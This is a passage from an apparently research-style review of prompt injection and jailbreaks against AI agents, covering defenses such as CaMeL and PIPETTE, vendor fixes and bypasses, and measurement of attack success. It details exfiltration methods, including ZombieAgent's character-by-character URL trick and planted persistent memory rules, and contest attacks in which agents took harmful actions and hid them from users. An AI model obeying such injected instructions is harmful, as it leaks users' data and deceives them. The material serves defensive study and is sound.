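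The study compares two trained agents, so that comparison doesn't show that training on attacks is worse than no training. In another of its experiments, a simple form of such training cut ChatInject's success rate against Qwen3-4B from 46 percent to under 4 percent.

He and colleagues think PISmith's collection was less useful because it contained so many versions of the same few attacks. An attack program earns its reward whenever an injection works, so once it finds a successful trick, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already complete, it can keep using that trick across tasks. PISmith and RL-Hammer both include a bonus for variety, but it is based on differences in wording. RL-Hammer's designers had found that their program could earn the bonus by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

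To measure variety of method, the team had a language model describe how each successful injection worked, then reduced thousands of descriptions to a short list of recurring tricks. A second step scored, from 0 to 1, how fully that list could explain the unfamiliar ChatInject attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped improving early on. The team then built its own attack program with a different bonus:

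bonus = A × (1 − E).

Here A is 1 if the injection works and 0 if it fails, and E is the extent to which tricks already on the list explain it. A reworded copy of an old trick has an E close to 1 and gets almost no reward. This program collected 8,299 injections on Qwen3-4B, more than either of the others, and after the same training the worst of the three attacks succeeded in 8 of 40 tasks. So having more attacks does no harm if they are different enough. The evidence for this explanation is incomplete because nobody has checked the language model's scores against human judgement, and the paper does not claim that repetition accounts for the whole gap.

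Training can also damage the agent. A model facing a jailbreak can simply refuse, but an agent that finds an injection in an email still has to use the rest of the email to finish the user's task. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, the agent earns

reward = U × (1 − A),

where U is 1 if it completes the user's task and A is now 1 if it carries out the attacker's. An agent that panics and stops earns zero, and so does one that obeys the attacker, so the score gives no hint of which mistake to correct. Another method, which trains the agent to copy correct actions, did worse. It reduced the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that Llama-3.1-8B could finish from 40 percent to about 16. An agent in that state may resist attacks partly because it does so little.

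PIPETTE, the team's full method, trains the agent to check, before it acts, whether the text it has just read contains instructions and whether each action it plans serves the user's request. It also rewards or penalises individual words in the agent's reasoning. On Qwen3.6-27B, the strongest model in the study, PIPETTE cut the success rate of the 248-attempt search from 70 percent to 5 percent, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 94 percent to 93 percent. On GPT-OSS-20B, it cut the search's success rate from 92.5 percent to 10 percent.

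Those rates are a real improvement, but I don't expect them to hold up against a determined attacker. The attacking model had only 4 billion parameters, and nobody told it how PIPETTE works. The same search with the same small attacker succeeded only 12.5 percent of the time against a Llama-3.1-8B version of MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, beat MetaSecAlign in 96 percent of cases. The target models may also differ, but a stronger attacker probably explains a good part of the gap.

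Untreated models have also become more resistant to old attacks. A 2022 attack that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions worked a quarter of the time on the older, smaller Qwen3-4B but never on Qwen3.6-27B, released in 2026. ChatInject still hijacked the newer model in 33 percent of cases, and the false-memory emails usually succeeded against well-known commercial models in 2026, so the amount of progress depends heavily on which attacks one counts.

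### Filtering what goes in and what comes out

A classifier is a second model that screens the main model's input or output and blocks whatever it labels unsafe. A vendor can add one without retraining the main model. It stops attacks that resemble those in its training data, and Nasr and colleagues consider it useful against unskilled attackers.

Skillfully written prompt injections can avoid looking suspicious. One that got past Protect AI's classifier read like an office policy requiring anyone who moved a calendar appointment to delete a certain tracking file. No single word marks it as an attack, and some companies might have such a policy. A simple list of banned phrases is an even weaker defense than a classifier. David C warns against relying on one because there are infinite ways to rephrase an attack.

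Strict filters also block legitimate text. PromptGuard stopped nearly all the ChatInject attacks on Qwen3-4B, letting through 0.24 percent, but it discarded the entire email or document each time it raised an alarm. The agent then completed only 16 percent of users' tasks, about half as many as it completed under attack with no filter. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks that require following some instructions from other people, such as a notice on a checkout page asking the agent to log in first. The classifiers from Protect AI and PIGuard could hardly distinguish these instructions from attacks, and the agents they protected finished almost no tasks. The same sentence can be trustworthy in a shop's notice and suspicious in a customer review, and a classifier that reads only the sentence cannot distinguish the two cases.

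Jailbreaks are easier to catch by filtering answers, because instructions for making a weapon are dangerous no matter who asked for them. But the classifier that does the filtering is also a trained model, and it makes errors that an attacker can look for.

### Blocking the way out

A vendor can guard against data theft by stopping data from leaving, even if the model can still be fooled. Microsoft did this after EchoLeak. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) suggests letting an email agent write only to trusted recipients and preventing an AI travel agent from opening web addresses it has composed itself. The second restriction is well chosen because EchoLeak hid stolen data in an address that the model had composed.

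Restrictions on where an agent can send data are ordinary code, so unlike a classifier, they don't depend on how the attacker words the injection. But they protect only the routes that somebody has thought of. EchoLeak got data out through a Teams service that was already on the approved list. An injected instruction could also do harm without sending any data out of the company, by making the agent delete files, save a false note about its user, or give a misleading answer.

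### Asking the user

A vendor can make the agent ask the user before it sends anything, deletes anything or spends money. If the user reads and understands the request, this catches many attacks, regardless of how the attacker fooled the model.

Users who approve thirty harmless actions a day may stop reading the requests. Meta lists users blindly confirming warnings among the ways its own rule can fail, and admits that approval does not suit agents that work in the background. An injection could also mislead a careful user. One that defeated Prompt Sandwiching was written as an access check that required the agent to add a new member to the company's chat before continuing with the user's request. A user who saw only a request to add a colleague might well approve it.

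A confirmation prompt also protects users only if they see it, and those who most want an agent to save them time have the most reason to turn prompts off. Constantin reports that Manifold rated the forged-click flaw in Claude for Chrome as high severity in normal use and critical in "Act without asking" mode.

### Taking power away from the model

All the repairs so far leave the agent's privileges intact and try to prevent it from misusing them. A more cautious developer can assume that any model that has read a stranger's text is under the stranger's control. David C cites a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing information from somebody should have no more privileges than that person. A stranger who emails a user can't send mail from the user's account, so a model reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

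These defects are harder to close when an agent logs in as its user. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without showing which actions anyone has authorised.

Meta's "rule of two" is a simple way to apply the idea. Until somebody can reliably detect and refuse injections, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of these properties in a single session:

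- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate externally.

The list resembles Willison's "lethal trifecta", but it also covers agents that do damage without stealing anything. Meta applies it to a hypothetical email assistant. The assistant could read only messages from people the user trusts, work in a test environment with no real inbox, or read everything but need approval before sending anything to strangers. Each version is safer but noticeably less useful than the assistant most people would like. Someone who took over a trusted friend's account could presumably still attack the first version. Meta also says the rule does not prevent less serious results, such as misinformation in the agent's answer.

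CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, gives up less. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two models. Suppose a user asks for a summary of Monday's meeting notes to be sent to Bob. A planning model sees only this request and writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and emails the summary to Bob. Ordinary software runs the program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary. If the notes contain an order to email the whole folder to an outsider, the planning model never sees it, and the second model has no way to send email.

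The attacker can still tamper with the content. The second model might write a false summary, which Bob would then receive. If the user had asked the agent to send the notes to whoever chaired the meeting, the attacker could also put a false address in the notes without changing the plan. CaMeL addresses this by attaching labels to every piece of data. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the labels record where the data came from and who may read it, and the software checks them against a policy before each tool call. The software could then refuse to send private notes to an address whose owner isn't allowed to read them. But someone has to write the policy, and a poorly written one will permit harmful actions.

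In tests by He and colleagues on Qwen3-4B, CaMeL reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 33 percent to 1.7 percent. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 62 percent to 58 percent, and from 44 percent to 37 percent when the agent was under attack. These losses look modest, but the AgentDojo benchmark may understate them. According to Li and colleagues, only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after starting. All 60 tasks in their own test require this, and CaMeL was much less useful on them. An agent that must settle its plan in advance can't follow an unexpected notice to log in, even a genuine one.

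The protection can also fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked three agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the database, another sent messages and a third coordinated them, all using CaMeL without added policies. The database contained an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The coordinating agent never followed the instruction, but it pasted the summary, with the instruction inside, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the email.

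This is very close to the careless programmer's mistake with the database command, and the remedy from Peters-Gill and colleagues is close to a parameterised query. It sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels, and the receiving agent's planning model receives only the instructions. On a multi-agent benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time with no protection, 0.2 percent when each agent used CaMeL separately, and never with this remedy. The loss of usefulness tended to shrink as models improved, and was modest for the strongest. That is encouraging, since many of the poor results from Li and colleagues come from tests with GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

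So David C's pessimism about the model does not extend to everything built around it. If a developer locks an agent's plan before the agent reads anything, nothing in a stranger's email can add an action to that plan. For that one rule, this guarantee is as strong as a parameterised query's. Locking the plan loses little usefulness when the job is predictable, such as paying a known supplier each month, but a lot when the user wants the agent to read the inbox and deal with whatever turns up.

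### Three meanings of "fixed"

When a vendor announces a fix for one of these defects, it may have closed only one route to the harm, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. CaMeL closes a large group of routes at once. An outsider can often check such a repair by confirming that an image no longer loads or that the agent no longer has a particular tool. But the model may be just as easy to fool as before, and another route may still be open.

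The vendor may instead have trained a classifier, or the model itself, to recognise the pattern in the report. The reported text then fails, as do texts that resemble it closely enough. Even the vendor can't easily tell how far the protection extends beyond them. The agents in the November study had been trained on thousands of successful injections, and other attacks still worked on them.

The vendor may instead have lowered the rate at which attacks succeed, as PIPETTE did on Qwen3.6-27B. The defect remains, and an attacker who can retry has some chance of exploiting it. For a user who faces only occasional crude attacks, the lower rate could still matter more than blocking any single attack route.

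The original attack will probably fail if a researcher tries it again after any of these repairs. That is good evidence that a bug like curl's has been fixed, but with a defect in a language model component it doesn't even show which kind of repair the vendor made.

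## How long does such a defect keep working?

A repair can stop the reported attack without removing the weakness behind it. An attacker may still succeed with a variant, or use the same text on another company's model. An instruction already saved in an assistant's memory may also stay there after the user deletes the email that carried it.

### A repair and its bypass

ShadowLeak, the 2025 attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, began with an email whose hidden text told the agent to find an employee's name and address in the inbox. The agent sent these details to the attacker by adding them to a web address the attacker owned and opening it. Radware, the security firm that found the flaw, gives the dates in *ShadowLeak*. It reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 June. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and acknowledged it only on 3 September. The researchers went public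 on 18 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*.

OpenAI also stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses. It could still open an address exactly as written, but it could not add anything to it, such as a secret. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the firm got around this rule. The attacker's email contained a ready-made address for every letter and digit, with instructions for ChatGPT to spell out the secret by opening them one after another. No single address contained private data, but the attacker could read the secret from the visits to their server. To keep the characters in order, Radware prepared a separate set of addresses for each position, so a ten-character secret needed 360 of them.

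Radware reported the bypass on 26 September, eight days after ShadowLeak became public and less than two months after the first repair. Bugcrowd, which handles reports for OpenAI, reproduced it on 30 September. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days after the report, and Radware (2026) announced the bypass on 8 January. The new attack didn't need Deep Research, because it worked through ChatGPT's ordinary connection to Gmail. But both attacks relied on ChatGPT following instructions in a stranger's email, which the ban on altering addresses didn't prevent.

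Other firms have found more ways to get data out. Check Point Research described a hidden outbound channel in the environment where ChatGPT runs code. Once a user pasted in a malicious prompt, every later message in that conversation could leak. Tenable found several flaws that exposed users' memories and chat history, including a bypass of one of ChatGPT's safety features. These flaws were still present with GPT-5. These cases show that repairs can fail, but we can't tell from them how often, because security firms publish the bypasses they find and few people write about repairs that held.

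### From one model to another

Some of the best measurements of how attacks spread come from a contest run by the company Gray Swan AI. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. The contestants controlled part of an email, file or web page that the agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and then hid this from its user. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, and the organisers reran 2,679 of the successful ones on every model.

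Attacks that beat a weak model rarely worked on a strong one. Those that beat Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the contest, and worked 1 percent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the 44 attacks that beat Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 percent of the time on each of the other models.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks which overcome strong safety training exploit a more fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions. That may be right, but the results could have other explanations. An attack good enough to beat the hardest target should also beat easier targets, whether or not they share a particular weakness. Contestants also beat Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 main scenarios, which may have been the easier scenarios.

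A template that told the agent it was inside a simulation with a control panel is better evidence of a shared weakness. With small changes in wording, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. The organisers grouped together 63 successful versions, all written by one contestant.

An attacker can also reuse the model that writes the attacks. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained such a model against one frontier model and found that it transferred well to others, including GPT-6-Luna, without further training. Where an attacking model succeeds only occasionally, the attacker can continue its training instead of starting again. A vendor that blocks every text the attacking model has written so far may therefore gain little time.

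Jailbreaks can keep working after they are published. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) rebuilt 30 published methods and tried them on ten models. Twenty succeeded at least half the time on six or more models, and the strongest succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on as many as eight.

### From one version to the next

Gemini 3 Pro was not in the contest, but Dziemian and colleagues later tested it on the same 2,679 attacks. They worked 16 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because contestants had developed some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But at most 369 were developed that way, and without them the older model's rate would still be about twice the newer one's. The improvement is large, but roughly 430 old attacks still worked on a model their writers had never tried.

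*JailMeter* (2026) found a similar trend when it tested 11 jailbreak methods on four Llama models and eight GPT models. Newer versions generally resisted better. Some small models also did well, but only because they could not follow the more complicated jailbreaks and gave useless answers.

A newer model may resist jailbreaks better in one subject but not in others. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) looked for universal jailbreaks, counting a method if it worked more than 75 percent of the time in at least one dangerous subject. With expert guidance, the search found ten for biology in xAI's Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, it found about as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3, or more. The same kind of search found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. *REPRO* (2026) reports that attacks found on Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 after small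 changes, but it did not measure how often.

A new version can be more vulnerable than the one before it. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that an automated method that keeps rewriting its requests succeeded 477 times against Claude Fable 5 and 670 times against the later Fable 5.1.

Success rates from different studies aren't directly comparable, because researchers disagree about what counts as a success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) sent a model the same forbidden requests several times without disguising them. The measured success rate was 100 percent when the judge looked only for refusal phrases, and 50 percent when another model judged the answers themselves.

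### Open weights cannot be recalled

A vendor that has released an open-weight model can publish a safer version later, but cannot change or delete the copies on other people's computers.

Someone who wants forbidden answers from a model has good reason to keep a copy of the old version, where the same jailbreak will work indefinitely and the vendor won't see it being used. Most people running old copies of curl, by contrast, would welcome the fix. Victims of prompt injection also want a safer model, but a company that has built a product around an old one may take a long time to replace it.

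### An instruction that stays in memory

In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an injection could write lasting instructions into ChatGPT's memory, an attack now known as SpAIware. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), a test of such attacks, cites both SpAIware and a February 2025 attack that corrupted the long-term memory of Google's Gemini.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, break such an attack into three steps: the assistant saves a false note from a document, the software retrieves it in a later conversation, and the model acts on it. The note might say that the user always wants exported files sent to a certain address. All three steps have to work, so the attack's chance of success is

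P = P(saved) × P(retrieved, if saved) × P(used, if retrieved).

If the three chances were 95, 70 and 75 percent, the attack would work about half the time.

Pulipaka and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not see the user's memory or take part in the later conversation. They had one language model write attack templates and another criticise the failures, until they had a template that worked with many different documents and false notes. GPT-5.5 saved the false note in up to 99.8 percent of cases and Kimi-K2.6 in up to 95 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 notes meant to influence an agent's actions, but the false-memory emails of July 2026 usually succeeded against an assistant running on the same model, which makes its low rate less reassuring.

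Many assistants retrieve the notes that most resemble the user's current question, so an attacker can guess what the user will ask and word a false note to match. Once an assistant had retrieved a false note, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60 to 89 percent of tests, depending on the model. When a separate program managed the memory, the full attack changed the assistant's conversation as the attacker intended in 41 to 74 percent of tests.

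ZombieAgent included a memory attack on a commercial product, ChatGPT. OpenAI had tried to prevent such attacks by blocking the memory feature in any chat where ChatGPT had used a connected service such as Gmail. It had also stopped ChatGPT from opening an attacker's web addresses if they came from memory. Radware found that ChatGPT could still use Gmail if it read its memory first.

The victim had to share one file with ChatGPT. Text in the file made ChatGPT save two rules to its memory. The first was to look for an email with a certain subject line whenever the user sent a message, and to follow the instructions inside. The second was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. The rules still applied in new chats. The first rule only pointed to the email, so the attacker could presumably change the instructions by sending another email with the same subject.

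*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) points out that some memories load in every session and others only when they seem relevant. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) considers the first kind a stronger form of persistence than a malicious email or calendar invitation that takes effect only when the assistant retrieves it. Programming agents such as Claude Code and Codex also keep files of preferences and project notes for future sessions, and *Bad Memory* (2026) studies injections aimed at these files.

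Some memory systems drop their oldest text when they run out of room, which would normally end the attack. *Zombie Agents* (2026) describes an injection that survives this by making the agent keep copying the attacker's instructions back into its recent text.

These attacks can keep working after a vendor trains its model to recognise the malicious email, because users who received it last month still have the false note. *MemHarmBench* (2026) points out that an agent may apply a planted rule in a later session, after the original content has gone. To complete the repair, somebody also has to find and delete the false notes, or stop the assistant from acting on them.

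### What shortens an attack's life

A vendor that hosts its own model can change it for every user at once, which makers of ordinary software often can't do. *Aftershock* (2026) found that Google's Pixel phones stayed exposed to flaws in Linux, on which Android is built, for a median of 181 days after Linux itself had the fix. That figure covers only eight combinations of flaw and phone, but none had the fix within 60 days. By comparison, OpenAI took about seven weeks to repair ShadowLeak for everyone.

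Nobody outside OpenAI could know the exact day the flaw stopped working, since OpenAI didn't tell even the people who had reported it. Someone holding an unreported attack on a hosted model likewise can't know when it will stop working. It may fail overnight because the vendor discovered it or because an unrelated update broke it. This uncertainty also lowers what a buyer should pay.

Vendors can update filters much faster than models. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) notes that retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. The paper's filter, a separate classifier, retrained itself every week on its own past judgements. This cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4 percent to 0.3 percent, while it wrongly flagged one harmless request in a thousand.

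Using an attack also risks exposing it. To jailbreak a hosted model, a user has to send the jailbreak to the vendor, who may keep a record. Piet and colleagues built a tool that could search such records for new methods. The tool separates the suspected jailbreak from the forbidden question, attaches it to other forbidden questions, and checks whether a model answers them. A universal jailbreak is especially easy to confirm this way because it works on so many questions.

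Piet and colleagues also come closest to measuring how long jailbreaks last. They collected 3,900 dated examples from February to December 2023 and trained a detector on the first month only. It missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 percent nine months later. Since it still caught nearly all of them, the results suggest that most later jailbreaks resembled the early ones.

The data probably exaggerate this stability. Many of the examples came from a website where users voted on jailbreaks, and the researchers sampled them in proportion to their votes, so an old, popular jailbreak could keep its votes after it stopped working. The study also assumes that attackers don't know about the detector, and it measures whether the detector recognised a jailbreak, not whether the jailbreak still worked on ChatGPT.

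### Does the wording fail before the technique?

Vendors can block an attack text they have seen, but they have no complete remedy for the underlying weakness, so a particular text will probably stop working soon while the technique behind it lasts. The evidence that techniques last is fairly good. Role-play jailbreaks were already common in 2023. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, released in October 2026, role-play and template jailbreaks drew unsafe answers 35.7 percent of the time, more than any other category. Attacks that directly tell the model to override its rules did so less than 15 percent of the time. The ranking depends on the models and questions tested, but role-play has kept working through several generations of models.

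It is harder to show that individual attack texts stop working quickly. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied Tensor Trust, an online game in which players protected a virtual bank account with written instructions to a language model and attacked other players' accounts. Players could read every attack on their own account, so a robbed player could see which text had worked and rewrite the defence.

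After players changed their defences, the exact text that had beaten the old ones succeeded 36 percent of the time, down from 86 percent. The success rate for that text and its near-copies combined fell from 52 percent to 22 percent. Against other players, the combined rate stayed at about 25 percent, so the changes in defence probably caused most of the drop.

The exact text and its family both lost about 58 percent of their earlier success, so these figures don't show that rewording an attack helps it survive, although the exact text lost more in percentage points. Chen and colleagues also measured the drop relative to other players over the same period. By that measure, it was 47 points for the exact text, 24.5 for near-copies and 16.5 for a looser family, which better fits the expected pattern. However, the margins of error are wide, and the broader families probably started from lower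 success rates. Even the looser families were groups of similar wording, much narrower than a technique such as role-play.

The exact text still worked more than a third of the time after the change, so it would be an overstatement to call even this defect short-lived. Attackers could also use a text on another account after it stopped working on the first. Within a week, players reused 10 percent of the attacks that had beaten them, compared with 0.03 percent of similar attacks they had never received. In 23 percent of the successful hijacks in the study, the attacker used a text they had first received from someone else.

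The game's records end in February 2024, and most of its defences ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Vendors have better tools than a player rewriting a paragraph, so a reported jailbreak may well stop working sooner today. No published study seems to have tested the same set of jailbreaks on a hosted model every day and recorded when each one failed. Vendors could probably use their own logs to work out how long jailbreaks last.

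## How can a failure that happens only sometimes be reproduced?

When a researcher tries a known attack on a hosted model and gets a refusal, they can't tell whether the vendor has fixed the defect or the attack just happened to fail this time. The vendor's staff have the same problem when they try a newly reported attack and it fails, and they have to decide whether to believe the reporter.

### Why the same input gives different results

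The most familiar cause is sampling. A setting called temperature controls how randomly each token is chosen. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same input should produce the same answer every time.

A language model often gives different answers to the same request even at temperature zero, the setting at which it always picks the most likely next token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, answered the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed in naming Feynman's birthplace, where 992 of the 1,000 responses continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

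The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer kept only three digits, 1,000 + 4 would round to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. But if it added the two 4s first, 1,000 + 8 would round to 1,010. A server handles users' requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the resulting tiny differences can change the answer when two tokens are almost equally likely. A model that is very close to the line between refusing and complying could therefore refuse a request when the server is quiet and comply when it is busy.

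Engineers can remove this variation. When Thinking Machines Lab made the calculations run in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. *LLM-42* (2026) argues for accepting this slowdown only on requests that need exact repeatability, such as safety audits, and a vendor could presumably do the same for bug reports. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws, is not enough, because the seed controls the sampling but not the batches, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out. Even a perfect replay shows only that the failure can happen, not how often users will encounter it.

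The vendor may also have changed a hosted model between two attempts, sometimes without changing its name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes. Some products pass requests between models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when the safety filter on Claude Fable 5.2 blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it if it concerns cybersecurity and Opus 5 if it concerns biology. Someone who reports a jailbreak of Fable may therefore have jailbroken a different model. Anthropic recorded about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, so Opus 4.8 might answer a request before the update and Fable might answer the same request after it.

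Whether a failure can be reproduced also depends on the hidden system prompt. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, a document describing its tests of the model, Anthropic reports that the model handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the programming interface without a system prompt. With Mythos 5, Anthropic addressed some weaknesses in conversations about suicide and self-harm largely by rewriting the website's system prompt. A researcher using the programming interface might therefore still find the old behaviour that a reviewer would not see on the website.

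Finally, the reporter's model and the reviewer's model rarely have the same text in their context windows. The reporter's assistant may have saved notes about its user, or read other emails before it reached the malicious one. A reporter who makes thirty attempts in one conversation also changes the conditions each time, because every earlier attempt stays in the context.

### Once in a hundred tries

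In October 2023, Google's first list of the AI bugs it would accept included harmful behaviour that an attacker can "reliably trigger" with a specific input (Google (2023)). A year later, Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* described how hard it had been to check such claims. The company had received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products. Staff sometimes could not reproduce a problem even from a well-written report with a clear screen recording. Closely related models responded differently, and an issue could disappear and come back as Google adjusted its models. Reviewers could not tell whether they were making a mistake, the report was wrong, or the failure happened "about once every hundred times" and they needed to keep trying.

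Some simple arithmetic shows why they were stuck. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose a failure occurs in 1 percent of tries. A tester who tries 20 times has an 82 percent chance of never seeing it. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs 299 tries, which at two minutes each takes about ten hours for a single report. But an attacker who gets the same injection in front of 10,000 people's email assistants can expect about 100 victims, and doesn't need to know in advance who they will be.

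A repair is also hard to test when the attack only worked some of the time. If the attack used to work half the time, ten failed attempts in a row are good evidence that something has changed, since chance alone would produce them about once in a thousand times. If it used to work 1 percent of the time, ten failed attempts in a row would happen about 90 percent of the time without any repair.

Google said it would explore ways to collect the technical details needed to reproduce these bugs without harming users' privacy. That could help a lot with a hosted product, because the vendor may already have a record of what happened. If the reporter gives permission and identifies the conversation, staff could confirm the failure without reproducing it. They would still need repeated trials to learn how often it happens.

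### One attempt, ten or a hundred

Some developers now publish attack success rates for several numbers of attempts. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four companies and found that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gave results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one test and at 1 and 200 on others. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score against known attacks. Google had published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta's results did not show how the success rate rose with more attempts.

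The table uses results from Anthropic's cards, as reported by The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The last column applies the formula to the one-attempt rate.

| Model and test | One attempt | More attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
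| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, controlling a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, newer injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, newer injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The formula predicts too many successes every time, and the gap is largest when there are many attempts. This is probably because some cases are much harder than others. Suppose an attack never works in half the cases and works 10 percent of the time in the rest. On average, it will succeed in 5 percent of cases after one attempt, about 33 percent after 10, and about 50 percent after 100. If every case had the same 5 percent chance, the last two figures would be 40 and 99 percent. The results for Opus 4.5 look more like the mixed example.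 So the formula works for one attack repeated under fixed conditions, but not for an average over many attacks and tasks.

An average success rate can also hide a very reliable attack. A one-attempt rate of 0.5 percent could mean that every attack text works once in 200 tries, or that one text in 200 works every time. In the second case, anyone who found that text could easily reproduce the attack for a vendor.

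The success rate also depends heavily on the product around the model. All 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, but when the model was controlling a screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. Adding safeguards to the screen test reduced the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts from 78.6 percent to 57.1 percent.

An attack that never succeeds in testing may still succeed occasionally. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That is a strong result, but if each scenario counts as one independent try, a true success rate of 2.3 percent would still produce no successes in 129 tries about one time in twenty. The test also covers only the attacks that the testers used.

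The table doesn't show how much Anthropic's models improved between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5, because the tests differ. TechFeed, a Japanese technology digest, reports that Anthropic dropped the older benchmark once its models were resisting nearly everything in it. Gray Swan launched a public tracker in December 2026 that allows comparisons between companies. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 percent of the time within 15 attacks and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 percent of the time.

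### Did the attack work?

It is often easy to tell whether a prompt injection worked, because the agent either took the action the attacker wanted, such as sending an email, or didn't. Judging a jailbreak requires reading the output and deciding whether it is harmful. Researchers usually give this job to another language model, which can judge the same output differently on different runs.

In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) asked the judging model for ten verdicts on each jailbreak and counted a success only if all ten were "harmful". Measured success was 12 to 24 percentage points lower than with a single verdict. The difference disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, which made its verdicts consistent, so it was caused by the judge and not the attack.

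Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that published success rates are systematically inflated. Their evidence clearly shows that the rates are unstable, but inflation is harder to establish. A judge that recognises a harmful answer 98 percent of the time will give ten correct verdicts in a row only 82 percent of the time, so requiring ten such verdicts also discards real successes. Their evaluation set had only 10 prompts, so one changed result moved the rate by 10 points.

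One attack has a published success rate of 80 percent, and one jailbreak text worked in only 5 of 10 repeats. These numbers need not conflict, because a published rate is often the share of forbidden questions that an attack got the model to answer at least once, while the repeats measure how often one text works again. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that if any single success counts, a researcher can raise the rate just by trying more often. A text that works 1 percent of the time would score 63 percent in a test that counted any success in 100 tries.

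A fair test also needs a comparison without the attack, because repetition alone can produce harmful answers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* measures how often a model gives unsafe answers to the original requests and then under attack. The undisguised requests in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* succeeded about 42 percent of the time by the team's informal count. Anyone who had added a preamble to them might have wrongly attributed those successes to the preamble.

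### What a sound report contains

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) asks researchers to record the model version, its configuration and the date, and recommends keeping the raw outputs. A vulnerability report needs these too, along with details of the attack and the surrounding product:

- the product, the date and time, and the version of the model that actually answered;
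- the settings, including temperature if the user can change it, the agent's tools and permissions, and whether memory was on;
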